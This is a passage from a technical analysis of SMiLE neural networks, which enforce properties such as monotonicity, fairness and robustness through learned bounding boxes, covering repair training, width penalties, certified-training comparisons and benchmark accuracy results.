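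Francobaldi and colleagues avoid this by recording which bound each component equals, since by the corner rule the worst embeddings lie at corners of their boxes. The stored counterexample consists of the two inputs and a list such as "upper bound of z₁, lower bound of z₂". Before each gradient step, the algorithm recalculates these bounds and passes them to the head, which is a quick way to check whether the counterexample still fails. It calls the solver only if the counterexample no longer fails. With the bounds recalculated each time, the violation falls only if the boxes shrink or the head changes, and its gradient can be used to adjust both auxiliary models and the head to reduce it.

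A repair can weaken the scheme by changing the sign of a head weight, because the worst corner then moves and a new search is necessary. The first repair in the table above changes the weight of z₂ from −1 to 0.4, which fixes the stored pair but leaves a difference of 1 between (1, 1) and (0, 0).

The other problem can arise because the solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, which may not be the worst one. Only the worst embeddings for a given pair of inputs are sure to lie at corners. If a component lies strictly between its bounds, the published routine records it as an upper bound, and the stored counterexample may not violate the property. An engineer could avoid this by keeping only the two inputs from the solver's answer and using the corner rule to choose the bounds from the signs of the head weights. The resulting pair of embeddings is at least as bad as the one the solver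 returned.

### When the search runs out of time

The solver's time limit doubles after each round without a result. Francobaldi starts with 2 seconds and allows eight rounds in his two-input benchmarks. If the limit applies to each round separately, a search that never succeeds takes 510 seconds.

When a search during the main phase ends without a result, the algorithm has no counterexample to put into the loss, so the next gradient step improves accuracy without regard to the property. It also has nothing to recheck, so it starts another search after that step. A few such searches in a row could take longer than the rest of the training run.

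Training is also slow once the solver has proved that no counterexample exists, because the next gradient step changes the weights and the proof no longer applies. The algorithm must then search again, and a proof usually takes longer than finding a counterexample. Searching only every hundred steps at this stage would save most of this time without weakening the guarantee, which depends only on the last search in the final phase.

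### The final repair

The final phase removes the remaining violations without using the data. For each counterexample, the algorithm minimises the squared changes to the weights of the head and both auxiliary models, plus λ times the violation, and again adjusts λ by dual ascent. It repairs one counterexample at a time, which was enough in the experiments. In the x³ illustration, the box widens during the main phase wherever the property allows it, and the final repair narrows it again.

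The backbone does not change in this phase, because the relaxed check does not use it. If the repair moves the bounds so that some of the backbone's embeddings fall outside them, clipping will change those embeddings. This may raise the prediction error, which this phase does not measure.

The repair can also flip bounds, since its loss omits the penalty on misplaced ones. Return to the difference of 3 that must fall to 0.2, and suppose for simplicity that only the four bounds may change. With widths w₁ and w₂, the stored counterexample gives a difference of 2w₁ + w₂. The smallest change moves each bound of z₁ by 0.56 and each bound of z₂ by 0.28:

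```
bounds of z₁:   0.56 and 0.44     width −0.12  (flipped)
bounds of z₂:   0.28 and 0.72     width  0.44
stored difference:   2 · (−0.12) + 0.44 = 0.20
actual difference:   2 · 0       + 0.44 = 0.44
```

The negative width reduces the violation computed for the stored counterexample, but a flipped component has width zero in the network, so the violation appears fixed when it is not. The guarantee still holds because the solver treats flipped bounds correctly and the next search finds the remaining violation. But z₁ is now fixed at 0.56 for every input, so the output depends only on z₂, whose weight is negative. The network's output used to rise with t, and now it falls or stays flat. Adding the penalty on misplaced bounds to the final repair would discourage this.

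If the final phase ends without a proof, both algorithms return the solver's upper bound on the violation. As printed, however, they compute this bound before the last repair, so when the loop stops at its iteration limit, the bound applies to the weights before that repair rather than the ones returned. One more search after the last repair gives a valid bound.

### How training fails

An engineer can recognise the main failures from a few measurements:

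| Failure | Likely cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bounds | Unlucky initial weights, or a repair that narrowed a box too far | Lower bounds exceed upper bounds on training inputs |
| Blocked gradients | Flipped bounds, or embeddings that lie outside their boxes | Clipping changes most components, and the backbone's weights hardly move |
| Near-constant head | Boxes that stay wide while the repairs shrink the head | The violation falls, but the outputs barely vary |
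| Repairs that undo each other | A queue that is too short | The violation rises and falls until the iteration limit |
| Damage from the final repair | Too many violations left over from the main phase | The error on held-out data jumps after the last gradient step |
| Timeout | Complicated auxiliary models or many input dimensions | The solver returns only an upper limit on the violation |

The first three failures can easily go unnoticed because they make the property easier to prove. A constant network passes every robustness and fairness check. A network whose bounds have all flipped has boxes of zero width, which removes the main source of counterexamples to a two-input property. The solver can therefore report zero violation for a network in which the backbone does nothing. The prediction error would reveal this only if the auxiliary models and the head are too simple to fit the data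 without the backbone.

### How often training succeeded

No theorem guarantees that either procedure reaches zero violation. For the two-input method, Francobaldi and colleagues cite classical results showing that dual ascent approaches a local optimum in the limit. Those results apply to a fixed problem, but here each new search changes the counterexample in the loss. A local optimum can also violate the property.

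Training reached zero violation in every reported experiment. These experiments include 144 networks in the main single-input benchmarks (54 for the synthetic functions, 75 for the forecasts and 15 for the labelling tasks) and 39 two-input networks in Francobaldi's dissertation (9 for monotonicity, 15 for digits and 15 for fairness).

These results show that the procedures can work on small and medium-sized problems with suitable settings, but they are weaker evidence of how often the procedures will succeed on a new problem. Francobaldi and colleagues chose their settings in pilot experiments, and their conference paper gives no failure rate for the settings they rejected. The embeddings in the two-input benchmarks have only eight components, and the monotonicity networks needed a tolerance to help them reach zero. The largest input was a digit image with 784 pixels, and the auxiliary models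 for it were linear. Among the networks with ReLUs in their bounds, the largest input was the crime data, with 100 features, and each auxiliary model for it had only four ReLUs.

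## Tightening the boxes

Narrower boxes would mean fewer false counterexamples and less over-enforcement, but ordinary training tends to widen the boxes.

### Why boxes grow

Clipping usually reduces accuracy, and the prediction error contains no term that favours a narrow box. Suppose the small network with the head y = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 receives t = 0.9, but the upper bound of its first component is only 0.8. The network then returns 1.2 instead of 1.4. The gradient of the error raises the bound until it no longer clips this example. After that, the example no longer affects the bound, so it cannot bring the bound back down, even if the last training step moved the bound far above 0.9.

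Francobaldi observed this growth in networks he trained for accuracy alone. The two auxiliary models moved apart during training, which gave the more flexible backbone more room between the bounds.

### Three penalties on width

He tried three ways to counteract the growth. Each adds a term to the prediction error. Write w for the widths *u*ᵢ(x) − *l*ᵢ(x) of the n intervals, a for the parameters of the head and m for the number of outputs:

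```
L1 = error + λ · (m/n) · (sum of |w|) / (sum of |a|)
L2 = error + λ · (m/n) · (sum of w²) / (sum of a²)
L3 = error + λ₁ · (1/n) · (sum of w²) + λ₂ · (1/m) · (sum of a²)
```

In L1, the gradient that narrows an interval does not weaken as the interval gets narrower, so a training step can easily push the lower bound above the upper one. L2 and L3 square the widths, which makes this gradient fade as the width approaches zero. Francobaldi gives unstable training as one reason for the change.

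Dividing by the head's parameters is a questionable choice. The relaxed check depends on the products |aᵢ|wᵢ, so a narrow interval does not help if the head multiplies it by a large weight. Suppose we divide the small network's embedding and its bounds by ten and multiply the two head weights by ten. The network's outputs stay the same, and its worst output over the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] is still 2.5. But the L1 penalty falls to about 1/87 of what it was, and the L2 penalty falls much further. L3 penalises large head weights separately, and with equal factors λ₁ and λ₂ its penalty rises about eightyfold, so it discourages this way of narrowing the boxes.

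### False counterexamples with and without a penalty

Francobaldi compared the losses on the synthetic task he also used to measure running times, with the same three backbones and two kinds of auxiliary model. He trained networks with each penalty, always weighted at 0.0001, and without any. He then ran the relaxed check on the ten properties and counted how many counterexamples were false.

Without a penalty, about 15% of checks produced false counterexamples. With L2 or L3, the share fell below 2%. If every loss was tested with all six combinations of backbone and auxiliary models, each percentage is based on 60 checks, so the number of false counterexamples fell from about nine to at most one. All three penalties narrowed the boxes, L3 the most and L1 the least. The error on held-out data changed during training much as it did without a penalty, except that L1 slowed training slightly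 with the smallest backbone.

These results come from one small task, and Francobaldi enforced no property during training. Enforcement would change the share of counterexamples that are false, because that share depends on how often the network really breaks the property. Once a network obeys the property everywhere, any remaining counterexample is false, however tight the boxes are. The share must therefore rise towards the end of a successful training run, when over-enforcement does the most damage.

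The count also ignores the size of a violation. Suppose the limit is 2, the check reports an output of 5, and the real network returns 2.01 for the same input. The counterexample counts as genuine, but a repair that lowers the 5 to 2 changes the network far more than necessary.

The algorithms Francobaldi uses to enforce properties don't include any of the three penalties, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding one would make an enforced network more accurate.

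### Narrower bounds in the small network

The small network shows what a narrow box can save. With the constant box, its worst output was 2.5, and the repair that proved y ≤ 2 also lowered its real outputs. Suppose the auxiliary models return t − 0.1 and t + 0.1 for both components instead. The worst case is then at t = 1, where both intervals run from 0.9 to 1.1:

2 · 1.1 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.8

The solver can now prove y ≤ 2 with the original head. The embedding (t, t) is always in the middle of its box, so clipping never changes it and the network still returns t + 0.5.

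The same boxes are still six times too wide for the earlier rule, which allows the output to change by at most 0.2 when t changes by at most 0.1. Boxes narrow enough to pass also limit which functions the backbone can contribute.

### Richer auxiliary models

The more closely the auxiliary models can follow the embedding, the narrower a box can be without clipping. The small network is an easy case because its embedding moves along a straight line. If one component were t² instead, the tightest linear bounds would be t − 0.25 and t, so the interval would be 0.25 wide. With one ReLU in each auxiliary model, the bounds could bend at t = 0.5, which would reduce the width to 1/16. Three ReLUs in each would reduce it to 1/64. The added ReLUs would make the solver's search harder.

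A richer auxiliary model allows a narrow box, but training may still leave the box wide, and accuracy may not improve. On Francobaldi's synthetic functions, networks with linear bounds reached an average R² of 0.819, compared with 0.814 for constant bounds. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.) On the forecasts, constant bounds did slightly better, with 0.958 compared with 0.953 for linear bounds.

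### Splitting the domain and rechecking suspects

Splitting the input domain helps ordinary verifiers but does not narrow a learned box. A designer could instead train a separate constant box for each region. In the small network, two regions are enough to prove y ≤ 2. For t above 0.5, both components lie between 0.5 and 1, so the largest output the box allows is 2 · 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. For smaller t, it is 1.5.

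Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of ten inputs produces 1,024 regions. Ordinary verifiers have the same problem. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) notes that in the worst case, splitting produces exponentially many subproblems, all of which the verifier has to prove.

An engineer can also leave the boxes as they are and examine the inputs that the relaxed check rejects. Running the network on one of these inputs shows only whether the property holds for that input. Covering nearby inputs requires an exact check that includes the backbone, though perhaps only for part of the domain. For example, with the bounds t − 0.2 and t + 0.2, the small network's worst output is t + 1.1, which exceeds 2 only if t is above 0.9. The relaxed check proves the property for the other inputs, so the exact check has to cover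 only the last tenth of the domain.

This would not help with the constant box, because the same false counterexample exists for every t. The exact part also adds the backbone back to the solver's problem.

### Shapes other than boxes

A box treats the components of an embedding as independent. In the small network they are always equal, so a thin shape along the diagonal would fit much better. A zonotope, which is the image of a box under an affine head, can be that thin. Each point in a zonotope is the centre plus a sum of vectors called generators, each multiplied by its own factor β between −1 and 1. With the centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single generator (0.5, 0.5), the zonotope is exactly the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the worst output is 1.5, the network's true maximum. Adding a second generator, (0.05, −0.05), thickens the zonotope and raises the worst output to 1.65.

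Koller and colleagues use zonotopes to verify ordinary networks. They describe a zonotope as the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional cube whose coordinates are the factors β. The set of inputs and the computed set of outputs share these factors, so the verifier can translate a condition on the outputs into one on the inputs. In their example, the first output equals 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2 and is unsafe at 1.5 or above, so only inputs with β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1 can be unsafe. These inputs make up one eighth of the input square, and the verifier can discard the rest and repeat the calculation on the smaller set.

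Using zonotopes in a SMiLE network would require a different clipping step. With a box, the network can clip each component separately, but finding the nearest point in a zonotope requires solving an optimisation problem. It would be simpler to have the backbone produce the factors β, clip those, and calculate the embedding from them.

If the generators keep fixed directions, however, a network with a zonotope is a SMiLE network with a different head. The map from the factors to the embedding is affine, so it can be merged into the head, and the factors lie in a box. In the small network, the diagonal zonotope is equivalent to a backbone that returns t once instead of twice, with the box [0, 1] and the head y = z₁ + 0.5. A designer can therefore get the same benefit by choosing a better embedding. Generators whose directions change with the input would offer something new, but the solver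 would then have to handle products of unknowns.

Koller and colleagues also use constrained zonotopes, which add linear inequalities on the factors and can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides. A constrained zonotope could fill the triangles that a constant box cannot. But the factors would no longer be independent, so clipping them one at a time would not keep the embedding inside.

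### When tighter bounds train worse networks

For a finished network, tighter bounds make a proof easier. During training they can do harm, as researchers found in certified training, which minimises an upper limit on the error that small changes to the inputs could cause. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several bounding methods. They then counted the test images for which they could prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 would leave the classification correct:

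| Bounding method used in training | Tightness | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, which uses intervals only for ReLUs that may be on or off | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN with intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, which uses zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score reflects how many images each method can certify on a normally trained network, and the loosest method produced the best network.

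Jovanović and colleagues show that the optimisation must cause the worse results, at least when one method is strictly tighter than the other, as hBox is compared with interval arithmetic. For any given weights, the tighter method certifies every image that the looser one does. The best weights for the tighter method therefore give at least as good a result, but gradient descent fails to find them.

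One reason is that some bounds jump as the weights change. An example is the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a learned weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 as long as w is at most zero, but it drops almost to 0 as soon as w is positive, because CROWN switches to a different line to bound the ReLU from below. The gradient on either side of w = 0 does not reflect this jump.

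The other reason is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, but CROWN's bounds can become ratios of polynomials. By Jovanović and colleagues' formula, the degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two ReLU layers of 100 units each. Gradient descent can easily get stuck on a loss built from such bounds. Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove these defects from the tighter methods, but fixing one often made another worse, and no modified method beat interval arithmetic.

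Later experiments support this explanation. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow local optima. In one comparison, smoothing raised the share of images certified after training with CROWN's bounds from 90.04% to 91.88%. Training with interval arithmetic certified 91.23% without smoothing and slightly fewer with it. Tight bounds can therefore produce better networks if the training method suits them.

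Interval arithmetic is still the usual basis for certified training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) systematically tuned and compared methods that build on it. Several newer methods combine interval bounds with deliberate attacks on the network. This makes the worst-case estimate less pessimistic but no longer sound, so a separate verifier has to provide the proof after training. For digits with changes of up to 0.3, the best newer method certified 93.95% of images, compared with 93.80% for plain intervals. The gap was much larger for small colour photographs with very small changes, at 64.41% against 55.99%.

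They also measured how close each network's interval bounds came to its true output ranges. When the permitted changes were small, networks with looser bounds had higher certified accuracy, because forcing the bounds to be tight had restricted the weights too much. There was no such clear pattern for larger changes.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared methods across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that interval-based training was still the state of the art, but that recent gains were smaller than earlier papers had claimed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that complete verifiers, by contrast, work better with tighter bounds.

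The problem with jumps probably does not apply to a width penalty in SMiLE. The corner rule makes the worst output a continuous function of the bounds and the head weights, however narrow the box is. With linear auxiliary models, the bounds also do not pass through layers where their sensitivity could build up. The restriction that *CTBENCH* found for small changes is more relevant, because a box narrower than the property requires limits the backbone without making the guarantee stronger.

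## Measuring what the guarantee costs in accuracy

A SMiLE network can be inaccurate for several unrelated reasons. The property may forbid correct answers, the boxes may exclude functions that obey the property, training may produce poor weights, or the data may be hard for any method to predict. The published accuracy figures combine these effects. The loss of accuracy is barely noticeable on time-series forecasts but large on handwritten digits. At the strictest robustness setting for the digits, SMiLE classifies and certifies 90.57% of images correctly, compared with 99.00% for a specialised rival.

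### Separating the costs

For single-input properties, Francobaldi and Lombardi use an oracle, which needs no training, to measure how much accuracy must be lost to satisfy the property. The oracle moves each true test label that violates the property to the nearest permitted value, then scores the resulting labels as if they were predictions. No network that satisfies the property can give a better answer for any test example, so none can score higher.

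The gap between a perfect score and the oracle's score is therefore the accuracy lost to the property itself. The gap between the oracle's score and a SMiLE network's score contains all other losses, including ordinary prediction error, because the oracle uses the true labels and a network has to predict them. For the same reason, an unconstrained network can score below the oracle even when the property causes a large loss of accuracy.

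A small calculation shows how misleading the second gap can be. Suppose the correct output is t + 0.5, with t spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the property requires y ≤ 1.2:

```
perfect predictions, ignoring the property      R² = 1
oracle, which returns min(t + 0.5, 1.2)         R² = 0.892
best straight line that never exceeds 1.2       R² = 0.73
```

Satisfying the property reduces accuracy by 0.108. The small network from the earlier sections loses at least another 0.162 because its embedding (t, t) and affine head can only compute straight lines. An exact check would not have allowed a better network than the relaxed check over the box does. The best line is 0.55t + 0.65, and the head 0.55·z₁ + 0.65 produces it and passes the relaxed check, reaching exactly 1.2 at the worst corner of the box [0, 1] × [0, 1].

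To measure the accuracy lost to the box alone, one would have to train the same backbone twice on the same data, enforcing the property once with the relaxed check and once with an exact one. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Francobaldi compares how long the two checks take, but not the accuracy of networks trained with them.

### Three single-input benchmarks

Francobaldi and Lombardi compare SMiLE with two simpler methods. Label correction moves forbidden training labels to the nearest permitted value and then trains an ordinary network. Output correction trains an ordinary network on the original labels and corrects each forbidden prediction when the network runs. Francobaldi and Lombardi do not report the accuracy of an ordinary network without either correction.

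The first benchmark has nine synthetic tasks. Each has 2, 4 or 8 inputs between −1 and 1, and the network has to predict powers of their sum (the first and second, the third and fourth, or all four). Each task has 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Six random properties per task, ordered by the oracle's score, give 54 combinations of task and property.

All methods, including the oracle, lose accuracy as the properties get harder, so much of the loss comes from the properties themselves. This is expected because the properties are random inequalities, unrelated to the function being learned. Output correction comes close to the oracle on the hardest properties. SMiLE performs similarly to its rivals in most cases, with an average R² of about 0.82. The published charts don't give the oracle's average as a number, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the 0.18 gap from a perfect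 R² comes from the properties and how much from the method.

The second benchmark uses 25 time series from the M4 forecasting competition, a public collection of business, economic and demographic data. Francobaldi first replaces each series with its step-to-step changes to remove trends. The network then receives eight consecutive values and predicts the next four. The property limits the difference between neighbouring predictions to the 90th percentile, the 95th percentile or the maximum of the differences between neighbouring values in the series. The maximum requires no loss of accuracy, because no true label can exceed it. The oracle also scores almost perfectly with the stricter limits, apart from a few outliers.

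On these forecasts, all the methods average an R² above 0.95, and SMiLE is about as accurate as the others. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which a constant box did not have to exclude any useful forecast.

Francobaldi chose series that label correction predicted well but on which it still broke at least one of the properties. This favours series that are easy to predict, so an average above 0.95 is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting generally. Requiring a broken property does make the benchmark a fairer test of enforcement, because enforcement can't be tested on a property that an ordinary network never breaks.

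The third benchmark has five datasets in which each example can carry several labels:

| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Labels | Average labels per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water quality | 1,060 | 16 | 14 | 5.07 |
| Flags | 194 | 19 | 7 | 3.39 |
| Yeast | 2,417 | 103 | 14 | 4.23 |
| Food trucks | 407 | 21 | 12 | 2.29 |
| Heart disease (CHD-49) | 555 | 49 | 6 | 2.58 |

The property forbids the rarest pairs of labels, with the cutoff set at the 0th, 30th or 60th percentile of pair frequency. At the strictest cutoff, the 60th percentile, a dataset with 14 labels has about 55 forbidden pairs out of 91. Francobaldi and Lombardi report that SMiLE performs close to competing methods here and sometimes better.

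Accuracy is measured for each label separately and then averaged, which makes the task look easier than it is. A network that never assigns any label breaks no exclusion rule, and by the figures in the table it would score about 81% for food trucks and average about 65% over the five datasets. The test sets are also small. Flags has 194 examples, so a one-fifth test split contains about 39.

### The effect of correcting labels before training

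SMiLE was also trained on corrected labels in all three benchmarks. Output correction used the original labels, because correcting them showed no significant benefit in preliminary experiments. Francobaldi does not report SMiLE's accuracy with the original labels, so we can't tell how much label correction contributes.

Correction can also reduce accuracy when labels are noisy. Suppose an input has the label 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the property requires outputs of at most 1. The average label is 1, which the property allows, and predicting it gives a mean squared error of 1. Correction turns every 2 into a 1, so the network learns to predict 0.5, and its error on the true labels rises to 1.25. Correction causes this extra error, not the property or the box. It can't affect the synthetic tasks, whose labels have no noise, but it could affect forecasts.

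### What the simpler methods give up

Label correction does not guarantee the property and often violates it on the synthetic tasks. Its violation rate averages almost 20% for the hardest properties and exceeds 50% in the worst cases. These violations explain why it sometimes scores higher than the oracle, since a network can only do so by violating the property.

These rates understate how often a network violates a property when it applies, because Francobaldi counts violations as a share of all test examples, including those to which the property does not apply. If a property applies to 60% of test examples and the network violates it on 50% of all examples, the network violates it on five out of six examples to which it applies.

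Output correction never breaks the property but can be slow. On the labelling benchmark, Francobaldi and Lombardi found it up to 2¹³ (about 8,000) times slower than the ordinary network that label correction produces. A SMiLE network took about twice as long as the ordinary one, whatever the property.

The factor of 8,000 probably reflects a general-purpose solver that starts from scratch for each prediction. With 14 labels there are only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible label sets. An engineer could list the permitted sets in advance and, for each prediction, pick the one with the highest total score, which takes a single matrix multiplication. That would be much faster for datasets with this few labels, though the list doubles with each additional label. For the linear properties of the other two benchmarks, Francobaldi considers the slowdown from output correction much less serious.

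### Changing the bounds and the backbone

Francobaldi and Lombardi also varied the design of the SMiLE network on the synthetic functions and the forecasts. The figures are averages of R² over all tasks and properties:

| Design | Synthetic functions | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds | 0.814 | 0.958 |
| Linear bounds | 0.819 | 0.953 |
| Small backbone | 0.819 | 0.962 |
| Large backbone | 0.823 | 0.958 |
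| Recurrent backbone (LSTM) | not tested | 0.950 |

They conclude that SMiLE is robust to these choices. The averages support this for single-input properties, but they can hide large differences on individual tasks. For example, a constant box can cover at most two thirds of a triangular safe region. This limit should reduce accuracy on the few synthetic tasks with such a region and not affect the rest.

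The small effect of the backbone has at least two possible explanations. Even the small backbone may be large enough for these tasks, or the property may limit accuracy so much that a better backbone can't help. The table does not distinguish between these explanations because it lacks the oracle's average. There is also no comparable table for two-input properties, where the form of the bounds matters most.

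### Monotone curves

The SMiLE publications have no oracle for two-input properties. Correcting one label can change which values the property allows for the others, so moving each label separately no longer works. For curves with one input, however, we can calculate the best permitted answer directly.

In the monotonicity benchmark, a network must fit x + α·sin(ωx) between −10 and 10 without falling as x rises. Each task has 800 training examples and 200 test examples. The best non-decreasing fit follows the target where it rises and replaces each dip with a flat stretch, placed so that the areas between it and the target are equal above and below. For α = 4 and ω = 0.8, this fit has a mean squared error of 1.48. The target's variance is 44.2, so no non-decreasing function can have an R² above about 0.97.

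The table gives SMiLE's published R², with the calculated maximum in brackets:

| | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0.4 | 0.91 (1.00) | 0.84 (1.00) | 0.83 (1.00) |
| ω = 0.6 | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.94 (0.96) |
| ω = 0.8 | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.97 (0.97) |
| ω = 1.0 | 0.96 (1.00) | 0.95 (0.98) | 0.91 (0.96) |

The results for ω = 0.4 come from the conference paper by Francobaldi and colleagues and those for ω = 1.0 from the dissertation, which leaves out ω = 0.4. The other six appear in both. (The maximum is for the whole interval, so a score on 200 random test points can differ slightly. A tolerance for small falls would also raise it a little.)

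For ω = 0.8, SMiLE is nearly as accurate as any monotone function could be. For ω = 1.0, it loses between 0.03 and 0.05 more accuracy than monotonicity itself requires.

The low score for ω = 0.4 is puzzling. Francobaldi and colleagues describe the tasks as increasingly non-monotonic as α and ω grow, so this row should be the easiest. The curve x + 2·sin(0.4x) never falls, since its slope is always at least 0.2, yet the SMiLE network fits it with an R² of only 0.91. The property can't explain this loss, and the boxes probably can't either, because the auxiliary models have enough ReLUs to follow such a gentle curve by themselves. The remaining explanations are training and a mislabelled row in the published chart. The scores for ω = 0.6 and 0.8 agree between the two publications, which makes mislabelling less likely.

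Francobaldi and colleagues call these results acceptable "even when the property is substantially violated in the data". They could make a stronger claim about the six tasks that both publications share, where SMiLE stays within about 0.02 of the maximum. But their lowest scores are on the tasks where the data violate the property least.

### Fairness

The fairness benchmark uses three public datasets: Compas (predicting whether a defendant will reoffend), Law (law school admission) and Crime (crime rates in US communities). The property limits how far the output may change when only race changes. Francobaldi and colleagues trained five SMiLE networks per dataset, each with a different limit ε, and compared them with an ordinary network and five networks trained by CertiFair. CertiFair (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) penalises unfairness during training but does not guarantee a limit for individual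 inputs.

Francobaldi and colleagues measured how well each network predicts on test data and the largest change in its output when they switched the race feature. The SMiLE networks' outputs changed much less than the ordinary network's. The SMiLE networks were also more accurate than the CertiFair networks, and their outputs generally changed less. The researchers say that SMiLE matches the ordinary network's accuracy. They present these results only as charts, so we can't give exact differences.

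Neither comparison includes the simplest baseline, a network that never receives the race feature and therefore satisfies the property with ε = 0. Its results would show how much accuracy must be lost to satisfy the property, much as the oracle does for single-input properties. If it predicted as well as the ordinary network, the property would require almost no loss of accuracy, and any loss by SMiLE would come from the method.

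The charts for Crime also suggest that outputs change less in practice than the guarantee allows. For networks with limits of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, Francobaldi and colleagues colour each pair of test inputs by how much the output changed, on a scale that ends at 0.03. Even with the loosest limit, the changes on test data therefore seem to stay below a third of what is permitted. The method may enforce the limit more strictly than necessary, but inputs outside the test data may also produce larger changes.

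### Recognising a handwritten zero

The digit benchmark gives the clearest numerical comparison. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Francobaldi and colleagues trained one network for each combination of five values of the pixel change δ (on a scale from 0 to 1) and three limits ε on the resulting change in the score.

The rival is CROWN-IBP, which trains a network against computed worst-case changes around the training images and certifies each new image separately. Francobaldi and colleagues also trained an ordinary network without any protection. They tested all the networks on the first 1,000 test images and measured three kinds of accuracy:

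- Clean accuracy is the percentage of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly.
- Attacked accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after a 100-step search for harmful pixel changes.
- Verified accuracy is the percentage that it classifies correctly and also certifies, so that no permitted change can alter the answer.

The SMiLE figures are averages over the three values of ε:

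| δ | Ordinary network: clean / attacked | CROWN-IBP: clean / attacked / verified | SMiLE: clean / attacked / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.60 / 99.50 | 100.00 / 99.90 / 99.90 | 98.80 / 98.47 / 97.57 |
| 0.025 | 99.60 / 98.40 | 99.80 / 99.70 / 99.60 | 98.60 / 97.90 / 96.37 |
| 0.050 | 99.60 / 90.40 | 99.70 / 99.40 / 99.20 | 97.87 / 96.07 / 94.33 |
| 0.075 | 99.60 / 75.70 | 99.60 / 99.20 / 99.20 | 97.07 / 94.20 / 92.37 |
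| 0.100 | 99.60 / 66.80 | 99.60 / 99.30 / 99.00 | 95.87 / 92.17 / 90.57 |

CROWN-IBP is more accurate than SMiLE in every comparison. At δ = 0.1, it fails to verify 1% of the images, compared with 9.43% for SMiLE. The unprotected network can't certify anything, but it withstands the attack better than SMiLE at the two smallest values of δ. SMiLE does better than the unprotected network from δ = 0.05, and by a large margin at δ = 0.1.

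The property reduces accuracy only slightly here, at least around real images. CROWN-IBP verifies 99% of them at δ = 0.1, so a network can be both accurate and resistant to small changes. SMiLE enforces a stricter property because its limit on the score also covers images that look nothing like digits, which may explain some of its loss of accuracy.

At δ = 0.1, SMiLE's verified accuracy is no better than that of a trivial classifier. Only 980 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are zeros, so a network that always answers "not zero" is right about 90% of the time. If its score is always −2, changing pixels cannot affect it, and −2 lies below −ε for every ε in the experiment. The network would satisfy the robustness property exactly and every image would be certified, giving a verified accuracy of about 90%. SMiLE's clean accuracy of 95.87% shows that it has learned to recognise many zeros, but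 its certificates add almost nothing to what the trivial classifier achieves.

### Why verified accuracy falls

The digit networks have linear auxiliary models. As shown earlier, this means the linear classifier *g*(*l*(x)) gives the same answer as SMiLE for every certified image x. The argument extends to any permitted variant x″ of that image, because the relaxed check also keeps *g*(*l*(x″)) within ε of the score for x.

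This means that, at a given δ, SMiLE's verified accuracy can't exceed the highest share of images that a single linear classifier can get right under every change of that size. CROWN-IBP doesn't have this limit because its certificates use the full network.

The ceiling falls as δ grows, because the linear classifier needs a larger margin to withstand larger changes. This explains the direction of the trend in SMiLE's results, but may not explain its size. One could test how much it explains by training a linear classifier directly to be right with this margin. If 97% of images could be verified for that classifier at δ = 0.1, most of SMiLE's shortfall would come from training. If the figure were about 91%, the linear bounds could account for nearly all of the shortfall. Francobaldi and colleagues do not report such a classifier.

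A comparison of the three values of ε shows that training does cause part of the loss. Francobaldi gives the separate results for δ = 0.1:

| ε | Clean | Attacked | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 97.20 | 93.10 | 90.60 |
| 1.00 | 96.00 | 91.90 | 90.30 |
| 0.75 | 94.40 | 91.50 | 90.80 |

In principle, ε should make no difference. If we multiply the head's weights and constant by 0.6 in the network trained with ε = 1.25, all its scores shrink by the same factor, and it satisfies the property with ε = 0.75. It classifies every image as before and certifies the same images, because a score above 1.25 becomes a score above 0.75. A network with ε = 0.75 can therefore have a clean accuracy of 97.2%, but training with that ε reached only 94.4%.

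The likely cause is that the training loss depends on the size of the scores as well as their sign, so a tighter limit on the scores changes what the network learns. The dissertation lists squared error as the loss for this benchmark and the conference paper's supplement lists cross-entropy, but both depend on the size of the scores. Francobaldi notes that verified accuracy has no clear trend with ε and recommends the largest value tested. An engineer could also train with an even larger ε and rescale the head afterwards.

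The conference paper's average therefore combines three training runs on effectively the same problem. At δ = 0.1, averaging lowers SMiLE's reported clean accuracy from a best result of 97.2% to 95.87%. The verified figures hardly change, so averaging does not explain the gap to CROWN-IBP.

### Training and prediction times

SMiLE is faster than CROWN-IBP on this benchmark. Times are in seconds:

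| | Ordinary network | CROWN-IBP | SMiLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training time | not given in the conference paper | 14,138 | 7,717 |
| Predicting the test images | 0.02 | included below | included below |
| Predicting and certifying them | cannot certify | 11.20 | 0.03 |

SMiLE needs about half the training time of CROWN-IBP and certifies images over 300 times faster. It only has to compare each score with ε and −ε, whereas CROWN-IBP has to calculate new bounds for each image.

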